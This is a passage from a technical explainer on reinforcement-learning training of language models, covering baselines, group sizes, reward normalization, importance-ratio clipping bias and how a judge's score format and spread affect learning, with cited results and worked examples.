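where $V$ is the prediction, and rewards are $-1$ or $1$. If four responses average 0 and the model predicted 0.4, the squared gap of 0.16 is below $1/4$, so the method attributes the gap to chance and uses 0.4. If all four fail and the model predicted 0.5, the weight on the group mean rises to 0.89 and the baseline is $-0.83$. A large disagreement also triggers more sampling. On six mathematics benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report improvements over GRPO of more than 10%. The method has a side effect, since the weight $w$ depends on the same rewards that the baseline adjusts. The harmless factor of $(G-1)/G$ becomes one that varies from prompt to prompt.

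*Running estimates.* Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, sample one response per prompt and store a number for each prompt. After each visit they update it by

$$\hat v(x) \leftarrow \hat v(x) + \eta\,\big(R - \hat v(x)\big),$$

with a larger $\eta$ if the policy has changed a lot since the last visit. The advantage uses the value from before the update, so it stays independent of the current response. Storage costs almost nothing, and nobody has to wait for the slowest response in a group. In simulated agent tasks with very uneven running times, that made training 4.35 times faster.

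Xu and Ding report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The gain can't be attributed to the baseline alone, because their method also rescales advantages across the whole batch and favours prompts with uncertain outcomes. The baseline's main drawback is that every prompt needs some initial responses and then repeated visits to keep its estimate up to date. Choi and colleagues consider this too much computation for a large collection of prompts.

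### Borrowing from other prompts

Prompts in the same batch also carry information about each other. If most of them succeed about half the time, and one prompt's three other responses all failed, its true success rate is probably above zero. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull each leave-one-out mean towards the mean of the other prompts:

$$b_i = (1 - \lambda)\,(\text{mean of the prompt's other responses}) + \lambda\,(\text{mean of the other prompts}).$$

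The best $\lambda$ for $n$ prompts is

$$\lambda = \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{v}{v + s}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{average reward variance within a prompt}}{G-1},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the prompts' true mean rewards. Suppose that 64 prompts have an average success rate of 0.5 and that $s = 0.05$. The average variance within a prompt is then 0.20, which gives $\lambda = 0.56$ with four responses per prompt and 0.36 with eight. The program estimates both quantities from the other prompts in the batch, so the gradient stays unbiased and the extra computation is negligible.

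Zeng and colleagues measured the effect with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. They generated 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems and computed a reference gradient from all the responses. They then drew small batches and measured how far each batch's gradient estimate was from the reference.

| Responses per prompt | Fall in the baseline's squared error | Fall in the gradient's squared error |
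|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% |

Both columns compare shrinkage with the leave-one-out mean. The gradient improves much less than the baseline does, as expected, because even a perfect baseline leaves most of the noise that remains after leave-one-out. The reductions in gradient variance were larger during training, from 11.2% to 67.1% depending on the model. Those figures compare separate runs whose policies had already diverged, so the controlled test is better evidence.

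The benefit of shrinkage is also smaller when a batch mixes different kinds of task, as batches of safety prompts usually do. With four responses per prompt, shrinkage lowered the variance by 14.7% on one type of logic puzzle and 11.8% on a number game, but by only 5.3% on a mixture of the two.

In one of their experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned judge, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Shrinkage raised the trained model's win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard v0.1, from 5.6% to 7.4% on the benchmark's second version, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. In a small-model test on grade-school arithmetic, averaged over five runs, shrinkage scored highest at every group size, but beat the runner-up by less than a percentage point. These gains are modest, but shrinkage adds almost no computation.

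### Weighting responses by the size of their gradients

The mean reward is not always the best constant to subtract. The baseline that minimizes gradient variance is

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s \rVert^2},$$

where $s$ is the log-probability gradient of the whole response. It is an average of rewards that gives more weight to responses with large gradients, because errors in their advantages add the most noise. It equals the mean only if the reward and $\lVert s \rVert^2$ are uncorrelated. Xu and Ding call the mean reward the variance-minimizing baseline, but this holds only in that special case. Han and Hu point out that longer responses tend to have larger gradients and often earn higher rewards, so the best baseline will often lie above the mean.

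The choice of baseline can matter a lot when responses differ in length. Suppose that token B in the example is a refusal that ends the response at once, while token A starts an answer with 100 more tokens. The refusal still gets a reward of 0.7 and the answer 0.9, but the squared gradient length is now 0.25 for the refusal and 25.25 for the answer. Subtracting the mean reward, still 0.8, gives a variance of 0.125. The best baseline, $b^\star$, is 0.898, almost the answer's reward, and it lowers the variance to 0.0025. That reduces the number of responses needed from 50 to about one. If the rewards were swapped, the best baseline would be just above the answer's reward of 0.7, well below the mean.

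Li, Xu and colleagues go further and let the baseline vary with the position $t$ in the response. With one reward at the end, their optimal token baseline is

$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lVert s_j \rVert^2,$$

where the averages cover only responses that are still running at position $t$. In the modified example, the baseline is 0.8 at the first token, where both kinds of response are present, and 0.9 from the second token onward, where only answers remain. All the wording tokens then have an advantage of exactly zero, and the gradient estimate has no noise at all. Real rewards differ among long answers too, so nothing this clean happens in practice.

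In practice, Li, Xu and colleagues replace $\lVert s_j \rVert^2$ with the proxy $\hat w_j$ from the previous section, which needs only the policy's output probabilities. For a group of responses, the baseline is then

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, \hat W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i \hat W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad \hat W_t^{(i)} = \sum_{j \le t} \hat w_j^{(i)}.$$

The method makes two approximations besides the proxy. First, its baseline is optimal for a simplified objective, because minimizing the full variance token by token is intractable. Second, each response contributes to its own baseline, which leaves a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

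The table shows the best scores that each method reached during training on two years of AIME, the competition mathematics test.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, with tools | AIME 2024, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| $b^\star$ for the whole response | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
| Optimal token baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

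Weighting by gradient size helps in every column. Letting the baseline vary by token makes little difference in the first column but a large one with tools, where responses are more uneven. Runs that used response length instead of $\hat w$ as the proxy collapsed early.

Li, Xu and colleagues also report that their method scored as well on mathematics benchmarks with four responses per prompt as with 32, while using 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with them. They did not show that the gradients were equally accurate, and an estimate from an eighth as many responses is probably noisier even with a very good baseline. The result suggests only that most of the 32 responses added little to the benchmark scores.

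### More prompts or more responses

A larger group improves the baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts in the same budget. As the previous section explained, one response per prompt gives the least noise if the baseline comes from elsewhere. With a leave-one-out baseline, a group of $G$ has about $1/(G-1)$ more response noise, so for a budget of $B$ responses the variance is roughly

$$V_{\text{batch}} \approx \frac{1}{B}\left( G\, V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{G}{G-1}\, V_{\text{responses}} \right).$$

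Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$G \approx 1 + \sqrt{V_{\text{responses}} / V_{\text{prompts}}}.$$

Groups of eight are best if the noise from sampling responses is 49 times the variance between prompts, and groups of four are best if it is nine times that variance. The formula for the best size does not include the budget. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a full analysis of GRPO's final performance. They find that the best group size depends on the training data and the model's architecture, but not on the budget or the number of updates. A group size that works in a small pilot run should therefore also work in a long one on the same data.

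Experiments that change the group size often change the total number of responses too. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares groups of 4, 8 and 16 with the same number of prompts per update and the same number of updates. The average scores for a single attempt were 46.5, 46.6 and 46.9. Quadrupling the number of responses therefore raised the score by 0.37 points, with one run per setting. The gain was larger, 1.9 points, when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This fits the idea that larger groups mainly help on problems the policy rarely solves, where a small group may contain no success to learn from.

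Group sizes can vary between prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, the total sampling noise $\sum_x V_x / G_x$ is smallest when each prompt $x$ has a group size $G_x$ proportional to $\sqrt{V_x}$. With pass-or-fail rewards and similar gradient lengths, a prompt with a 50% success rate then gets about five times as many responses as one with 99%. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives a square-root rule of this kind for groups of prompts with similar difficulty. At the same average budget as GRPO, its method raised the share of mathematics problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 9% to 11%.

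Group sizes can be chosen for aims other than minimizing variance. A prompt that the policy solves one time in ten has a lower reward variance than one it solves half the time, so the square-root rule gives it fewer responses. In *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) would give it more, because the policy learns nothing from a group with no success. They found that over 28% of the problems in a standard mathematics set needed at least eight attempts from a three-billion-parameter Llama model before the first correct answer. Their method decides after each response which prompt should get the next one. It stops sampling prompts that already have mixed results and uses the saved responses on those that don't. Both research teams report better training than with equal group sizes, so the evidence does not yet favour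 one aim over the other.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

After subtracting the group mean, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

For a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages are as follows. (The standard deviation here has $G-1$ in its denominator. Some papers use $G$, which makes the rescaled values about 7% larger, so that a lone success gets 2.65.)

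| Successes out of 8 | Success, mean subtracted | Failure, mean subtracted | Success, after dividing | Failure, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Even before division by the group's standard deviation, a lone success has a large advantage because its score is far above the group's mean. The division multiplies every advantage in that group by 2.83, compared with 1.87 in a group with four successes. Prompts that are very hard or very easy for the policy therefore gain weight relative to those in between.

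This changes what the policy is learning to maximize. If $p$ is a prompt's success rate, plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$. With a large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns this into

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big( 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p} \big).$$

Zhou and colleagues credit Davis and Recht with proving that GRPO optimizes an arcsine transformation of this kind instead of the expected reward. The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so prompts at those extremes would get five times the weight of a prompt at 50%. With groups of eight, a binomial calculation gives them only about 1.4 times the weight, because most of their groups have identical rewards and contribute nothing.

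*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that GRPO's update is largest when half the group succeeds. This is compatible with the previous result, which measures something different. The total size of the advantages in a group is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it, where $p$ is now the share of successes. Both peak at one half. A group with one success in eight has 66% of the peak size with the division and 44% without it. GRPO therefore still learns most from evenly split groups, but by a smaller margin than it would without the division.

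The extra weight can help in safety training. If seven of eight responses are safe, the one unsafe response gets an advantage of −2.47 instead of −0.875, and rare unsafe responses are what the training is meant to remove. But the extra weight also amplifies a judge's mistakes, since the only pass on a very hard prompt may be a false one.

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is stronger when the judge returns fine-grained scores. Suppose half of a large group scores 0.801 and the other half 0.799. The division gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A difference that may be only noise in the judge then moves the policy as much as a real one. Zeng and colleagues omit the division, citing findings that it biases the objective without improving results. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Xu and Ding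 do. This handles reward models whose scores have no natural scale, and it doesn't change the relative weights of the prompts.

### Dividing by length

GRPO's original objective also averages over the tokens within each response before it averages over responses, which divides the advantage by the response's length. If two harmful responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token gets a push of −0.01 in the shorter response and −0.001 in the longer one. The objective therefore penalizes harmful responses less per token the longer they are. Among good responses, it reinforces the short ones most strongly per token.

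Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops both divisors. According to Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, its designers removed the length divisor because it gives too much weight to short correct responses and too little to long incorrect ones, and the standard deviation because it biases training towards prompts of certain difficulties. This leaves the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by the gradient of the whole response, which Han and Hu note is practically the same as leave-one-out REINFORCE. The length divisor does limit how much noise a very long response can add, but the optimal token baseline addresses the same noise without changing the objective as the divisor does.

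### Samples from an older policy

So far, the responses have all come from the current policy. They can also come from a slightly older copy, or from software that computes slightly different probabilities. To correct for the mismatch, each sample is weighted by an *importance ratio*, which is the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

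A response-level ratio is the product of the ratios of the response's tokens, $w = \prod_t \rho_t$. It gives the correct gradient on average, and the proof that baselines are safe still holds, but it can become so extreme that a few responses with huge ratios dominate the batch. For a 500-token response, the ratio is 145 if every token is 1% more probable under the current policy, and 0.0066 if every token is 1% less probable.

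Token-level ratios use each factor on its own. They correct the choice of each token but not the choice of the text before it, which still follows the older policy, so their gradient belongs to a substitute objective. Han and Hu explain that a small enough step along this gradient improves on the policy that generated the responses, but if that policy was worse than the current one, the update can still make the current policy worse.

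PPO and GRPO use token-level ratios and add *clipping*. For a token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, they maximize

$$\min\big( \rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A \big),$$

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it is more than 20% more probable than when it was sampled. A token with a negative advantage stops once it is more than 20% less probable. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, its gradient remains in full. DAPO sets different limits for increases and decreases to encourage exploration. GSPO, another variant, replaces the token-level ratios with one for the whole response.

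Other methods apply a limit that depends only on the ratio. They cap large ratios (truncation), force all ratios into a range, or discard samples whose ratios fall outside a range (masking). All three reduce noise but introduce some bias. In October 2026 Han and Hu showed that the bias depends on how the limits interact with the baseline.

The earlier example of an older policy shows the mechanism. The older policy chose A with probability 0.6, and the current one chooses it with probability 0.5. The full ratios are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, and they bring the average gradient of a token back to zero. If we limit the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average becomes

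$$0.6 \times 0.833 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.01.$$

This small push towards A has nothing to do with the reward. With a response-level ratio, the leftover average is the same for every response to the prompt, and subtracting the group mean cancels it, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. With token-level ratios, the leftovers add up along each response, and their sum can differ from one response to the next. If it is correlated with the reward, the group mean cannot cancel it. The expected gradient then contains the extra term

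$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\Big( R,\ \sum_t \bar s_t \Big),$$

where $\bar s_t$ is the average weighted gradient of the token at position $t$, given the text before it.

Suppose that all tokens share one parameter and that the leftover is 0.01 at every token. Half the responses have 100 tokens and a reward of 0.9, and the other half have 50 tokens and a reward of 0.7. The leftovers then add up to 1 in each long response and 0.5 in each short one. The covariance between these sums and the reward is 0.025, half the true gradient in the original example, and sampling more responses will not remove it. If all responses had the same length, the covariance would be zero.

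To correct the bias, Han and Hu subtract $\bar s_t$ from each token's weighted gradient, a step called *score centering*. This is feasible at the token level because $\bar s_t$ is a sum over the vocabulary, whereas the equivalent for whole responses would be a sum over every possible text. They recommend score centering whenever a system limits token-level ratios, with either a group mean or a constant baseline. With response-level ratios, the group mean is enough. Han and Hu give proofs but no training runs, so they do not measure how large the bias is in real systems. PPO's rule also depends on the sign of the advantage, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The bias is most likely to matter when reward and length are strongly related, for example when a judge prefers short refusals to long answers or the reverse.

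## Choosing the form of the judge's score

A judge can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy slowly, because the size of the updates depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose the judge in the coin-flip example gives 0.801 and 0.799 instead of 0.9 and 0.7. The ranking is the same, but the true gradient falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, so at the same learning rate the policy initially learns a hundred times more slowly.

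If the scores contained no random error, a learning rate a hundred times larger would make up for the smaller gradient, because the sampling noise shrinks with it. With the exact mean as the baseline, about 100 responses would be enough with either judge. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the number required rises to 101 with the original judge and 10,200 with the compressed one, because that standard deviation is five times the real difference between the compressed judge's two scores.

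### Accuracy and reward spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, treat ranking and separation as two different properties of a judge. They compare the judge's score $r$ with a gold label $r_G$, a more trusted score that stands for what the developer really wants. For a given prompt and a given way of drawing pairs of responses, *accuracy* is the share of pairs that the two rank the same way:

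$$\text{acc} = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y) - r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y) - r_G(y'))\big].$$

Reward spread is a variance, so it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent responses from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

Accuracy measures only how often the judge scores the better response higher, and spread measures only how far apart the scores are. Spread also depends on the policy, because a judge that separates two kinds of response very well produces no spread if the policy writes only one of them.

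Low spread limits the gradient. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the true gradient unchanged, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[r]}\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s \rVert^2},$$

where $s$ is the log-probability gradient of the whole response. In the example, the limit is $0.1 \times 5.02 = 0.50$ with the original scores and 0.005 with the compressed ones.

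A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when spread is low, which keeps the parameters from moving far. They conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

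$$\frac{c}{L^2 J^2} \cdot \big(\text{average reward spread at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length, $J$ measures how strongly the network's outputs change with its parameters, and $c$ depends on the desired improvement and the KL penalty. The bound applies to both the gold label and the judge's score. Cutting the spread by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound is only a lower limit, and dividing by $L^2$ makes it weak for long responses, so it cannot predict how long a real run will take.

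### When the more accurate judge is slower

Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate judge can make training arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it much faster. The accurate judge ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate judge gives a score of 1 to a single good response and low scores to the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it may rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but those are the pairs that contain the good response, and the policy moves towards it.

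Training with the inaccurate judge is faster than with the more accurate one, but it can still be very slow. The time is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the good response, and a particular 500-token response can easily have a probability below $10^{-77}$. The theorem shows that accuracy alone cannot guarantee fast training, but it is not a reason to prefer inaccurate judges. A more general version shows that fast and slow judges exist at almost every level of accuracy.

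A related theorem shows that the best judge depends on the policy. For example, two judges might each reward a different good response. A policy that almost never writes the response the first judge rewards learns very slowly from that judge, even if the judge is an excellent choice for another policy.

The proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so sampling noise plays no part in the results. The two theorems about comparing judges also assume a *tabular* policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt and cannot generalize from one response to another, but the lower limit on training time covers ordinary language models. These results concern training by policy gradient, whereas best-of-N sampling generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It uses only the ranking of the responses, so a perfectly accurate judge is always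 optimal for it.

### Testing judges with different spreads

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with leave-one-out REINFORCE and two responses per prompt. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold labels. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gold scores 1,000-fold on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They put all the judges on a common overall scale, so the differences in spread below are not just differences in units.

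| Judge | Reward spread | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold label, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold label itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

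The shrunken judge raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate judges did, which is not very surprising because it provides almost no signal on half the prompts. In the last row, training on one of the imperfect judges raised the gold score faster than training on the gold label during roughly the first full pass through the prompts. But the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges, and it could fall.

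Halfway through the first pass, reward spread correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the judge's own score and at 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy on the dataset's responses correlated at −0.51 with the rise in the gold score. These figures come from a handful of judges, one of them built to make accuracy look unhelpful. In three variants of the experiment with a one-billion-parameter policy, spread correlated with the gold score at only 0.41, 0.39 and 0.26. An average of spread and accuracy correlated more strongly than spread alone in all three, though only slightly in the last.

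Tests with four public reward models also showed that the best judge depends on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored 74.5 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored 90.9. Training with the Tulu judge raised the gold score more than training with GRM (0.320 against 0.278) when the policy was a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Razin and colleagues had fine-tuned, but less (0.097 against 0.124) when it was Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. A third judge, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest spread for every policy and the largest gains on its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and never produced the largest gain in the gold score.

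### How much normalization helps

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of scale. With this division, both versions of the gold label in the experiment above would give nearly the same advantages, even though one was shrunk 1,000-fold. When there are only two responses per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

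Razin and colleagues did not run GRPO with the shrunken judge, but they repeated the test of public judges using GRPO. The fine-tuned Llama policy's gains in the gold score were between 0.274 and 0.290 for all four judges, differences small enough to be noise, and the Tulu judge no longer led. RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest rise in its own score. Since the size of the gaps no longer affected the advantages, part of that rise is probably a measurement effect, because the same change in behaviour moves a widely spread score further.

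Normalization cannot help when all the rewards in a group are equal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that such a group contains no contrast to learn from.

Normalization can amplify noise when the rewards differ only slightly (see the previous section). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case for scores on a fixed grid. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth scores one step higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single success among seven failures, no matter how small the step is.

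*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each reward as true quality plus random error. After normalization every group has the same total weight, but the share of its variance that comes from quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

Suppose the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.02. In a group of responses whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, differences in true quality account for 96% of the variance in scores. In a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.005, they account for only 6%. Normalizing by the standard deviation of the scores still gives both groups equal weight, measured by squared advantages. Subtracting only the mean would give the second group about 1/24 of the first group's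 weight.

The same paper tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward model as the judge. Leaving out the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the argument for the division, which is that it steadies training by evening out the size of updates across prompts. That argument is strong for exact rewards, but a learned judge's small differences are often not worth amplifying. Scoring a few hundred responses several times each would show how much of the spread in scores is random error, though not whether the judge is consistently wrong.

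Another option is to train on fewer prompts with low reward spread. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six groups by spread. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with spread, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed flat, so those two terms dominated the updates on low-spread prompts. Keeping only the prompts with the highest spread improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to predict each prompt's spread before it generates full responses, which sped up training by up to 2.1 times. But if the judge is unreliable, selecting for high spread also selects the prompts on which the judge's scores are most random.

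### Verdicts and ratings

The simplest score is a yes-or-no verdict. Zheng and colleagues note that a score between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, and a yes-or-no score always reaches this maximum. The verdicts in a group therefore have the largest possible variance for their mean when some responses pass and others fail, but no variance when all pass or all fail. If the policy passes 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight responses will have identical verdicts.

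A rating from 0 to 10 can separate responses that are all acceptable. Suppose eight responses about household cleaners all warn against mixing bleach with ammonia, but some explain the danger better. The advantages in the table are computed after the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Verdict | Advantage from verdict | Rating | Rating advantage, mean subtracted | Rating advantage, after dividing |
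|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 5 | yes | 0 | 7 | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 7 | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| 7 | yes | 0 | 6 | −0.15 | −0.94 |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 5 | −0.25 | −1.56 |

All 28 pairs of responses tie under the verdict, but only two tie under the rating. This is an improvement if the ratings measure real differences between responses. If response 8 really is vaguer than response 1, the policy can now learn from the difference, but if the judge would reverse their order on a second run, it is better to score them as tied.

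### Probabilities, comparisons and rubrics

A judge's probabilities can provide a finer score without an extra call. The training program can replace a yes/no verdict with the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", or a single rating with the expected rating. For example, a judge that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives a score of 7.4. Exact ties become rare, but a confident judge's scores may still be close together. Converting probabilities to log-odds spreads them out, turning 0.998 and 0.982 into 6.2 and 4.0, but it also magnifies errors. If the judge reasons in writing first, the probability reflects only that one piece of reasoning, and another run may give a different number.

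In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. A response's score can be the share of the others that it beats. The average share is always one half, so there is no baseline to estimate. If the judge is consistent, the shares are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 however similar the responses are, so pairwise comparison can exaggerate small differences just as normalization does. Comparing every response with one fixed reference takes only eight calls, but this gives a yes-or-no score again, with the same risk of ties.

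A weighted rubric splits the judgment into criteria. A common way to combine $K$ yes-or-no verdicts $z_k$ with weights $w_k$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

For the question about cleaners, a rubric might give 5 points for the warning about bleach and ammonia, 3 for naming other dangerous mixtures, 2 for advice on what to do after exposure, and −4 for a false statement. A response with the bleach and ammonia warning, the advice and a false statement gets $(5 + 2 - 4)/10 = 0.3$. Responses tie less often when their scores combine several verdicts than when each score comes from one.

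The sum also lets good qualities offset bad ones. A response that satisfies every positive criterion but contains a dangerous error still gets 0.6, twice the score of a harmless response that only names other mixtures. If no amount of helpfulness should excuse a failure, a cap like the one in Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward is safer than a negative weight.

### Comparing score formats in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) tested several of these choices in medicine and science. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, scored responses against a weighted rubric written for each question. In the standard setup, it considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-OSS-120B graded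 the trained policies on two tests per subject, giving 16 comparisons for each choice of format.

Ties were common even with rubrics of several criteria. In the standard setup, 26% to 38% of response pairs had equal rewards, and in 3% to 8% of groups all responses had the same reward. Replacing verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced groups with identical rewards in seven.

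Policies trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. The table shows the gain from ratings in percentage points, with the sum of the two formats' standard deviations across runs in brackets.

| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 (1.3) | −1.1 (1.8) | +2.9 (9.2) | +3.1 (2.2) |
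| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 (1.7) | +0.5 (1.1) | +1.9 (3.3) | +1.5 (1.1) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judge Qwen2.5-3B | −0.8 (1.3) | +0.2 (1.2) | −0.3 (1.9) | −1.1 (0.7) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judge GPT-OSS-20B | +0.8 (0.7) | +0.5 (0.9) | +3.2 (2.1) | −0.2 (1.8) |

The average gain from ratings is 0.7 points. Only five of the 16 differences are larger than the number in brackets, four in favour of ratings and one against. Ratings were ahead in ten of the 16 comparisons, but a result at least that good would occur about 23% of the time if each comparison were a fair coin flip. Ratings look more useful with the larger judge than with the smaller one. They were ahead in seven of eight comparisons with the larger judge and three of eight with the smaller.

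The order of critique and verdict mattered more, at least for the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues compared a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best result in 12 of 16 settings, including two ties. With the smaller judge, this order was best or tied for best in all eight settings and scored on average 1.8 points higher than putting the critique first. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference between the two orders was close to zero.

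Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. A critique written after the verdict cannot change it, so any advantage over a verdict alone must come from the different instructions in the prompt. The training program can therefore stop the judge as soon as the verdict appears.

Asking the judge about all the criteria in one call saves computation, but it was better in only six of the 16 comparisons and was 0.8 points worse on average. The smaller judge became more lenient, especially on criteria early in the list. When it scored Qwen3-1.7B's science responses this way, tied pairs rose from 26% to 64% and uniform groups from 3% to 34%.

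### Better judgments did not always train better policies

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the judgments agreed with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings agreed less well with this reference than yes-or-no verdicts did in all four combinations of policy and subject, although ratings usually trained better policies. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off loses only a tenth of the credit while a wrong verdict loses all of it. Ratings changed less than verdicts when the judge scored the same response again or received stricter or more lenient instructions.

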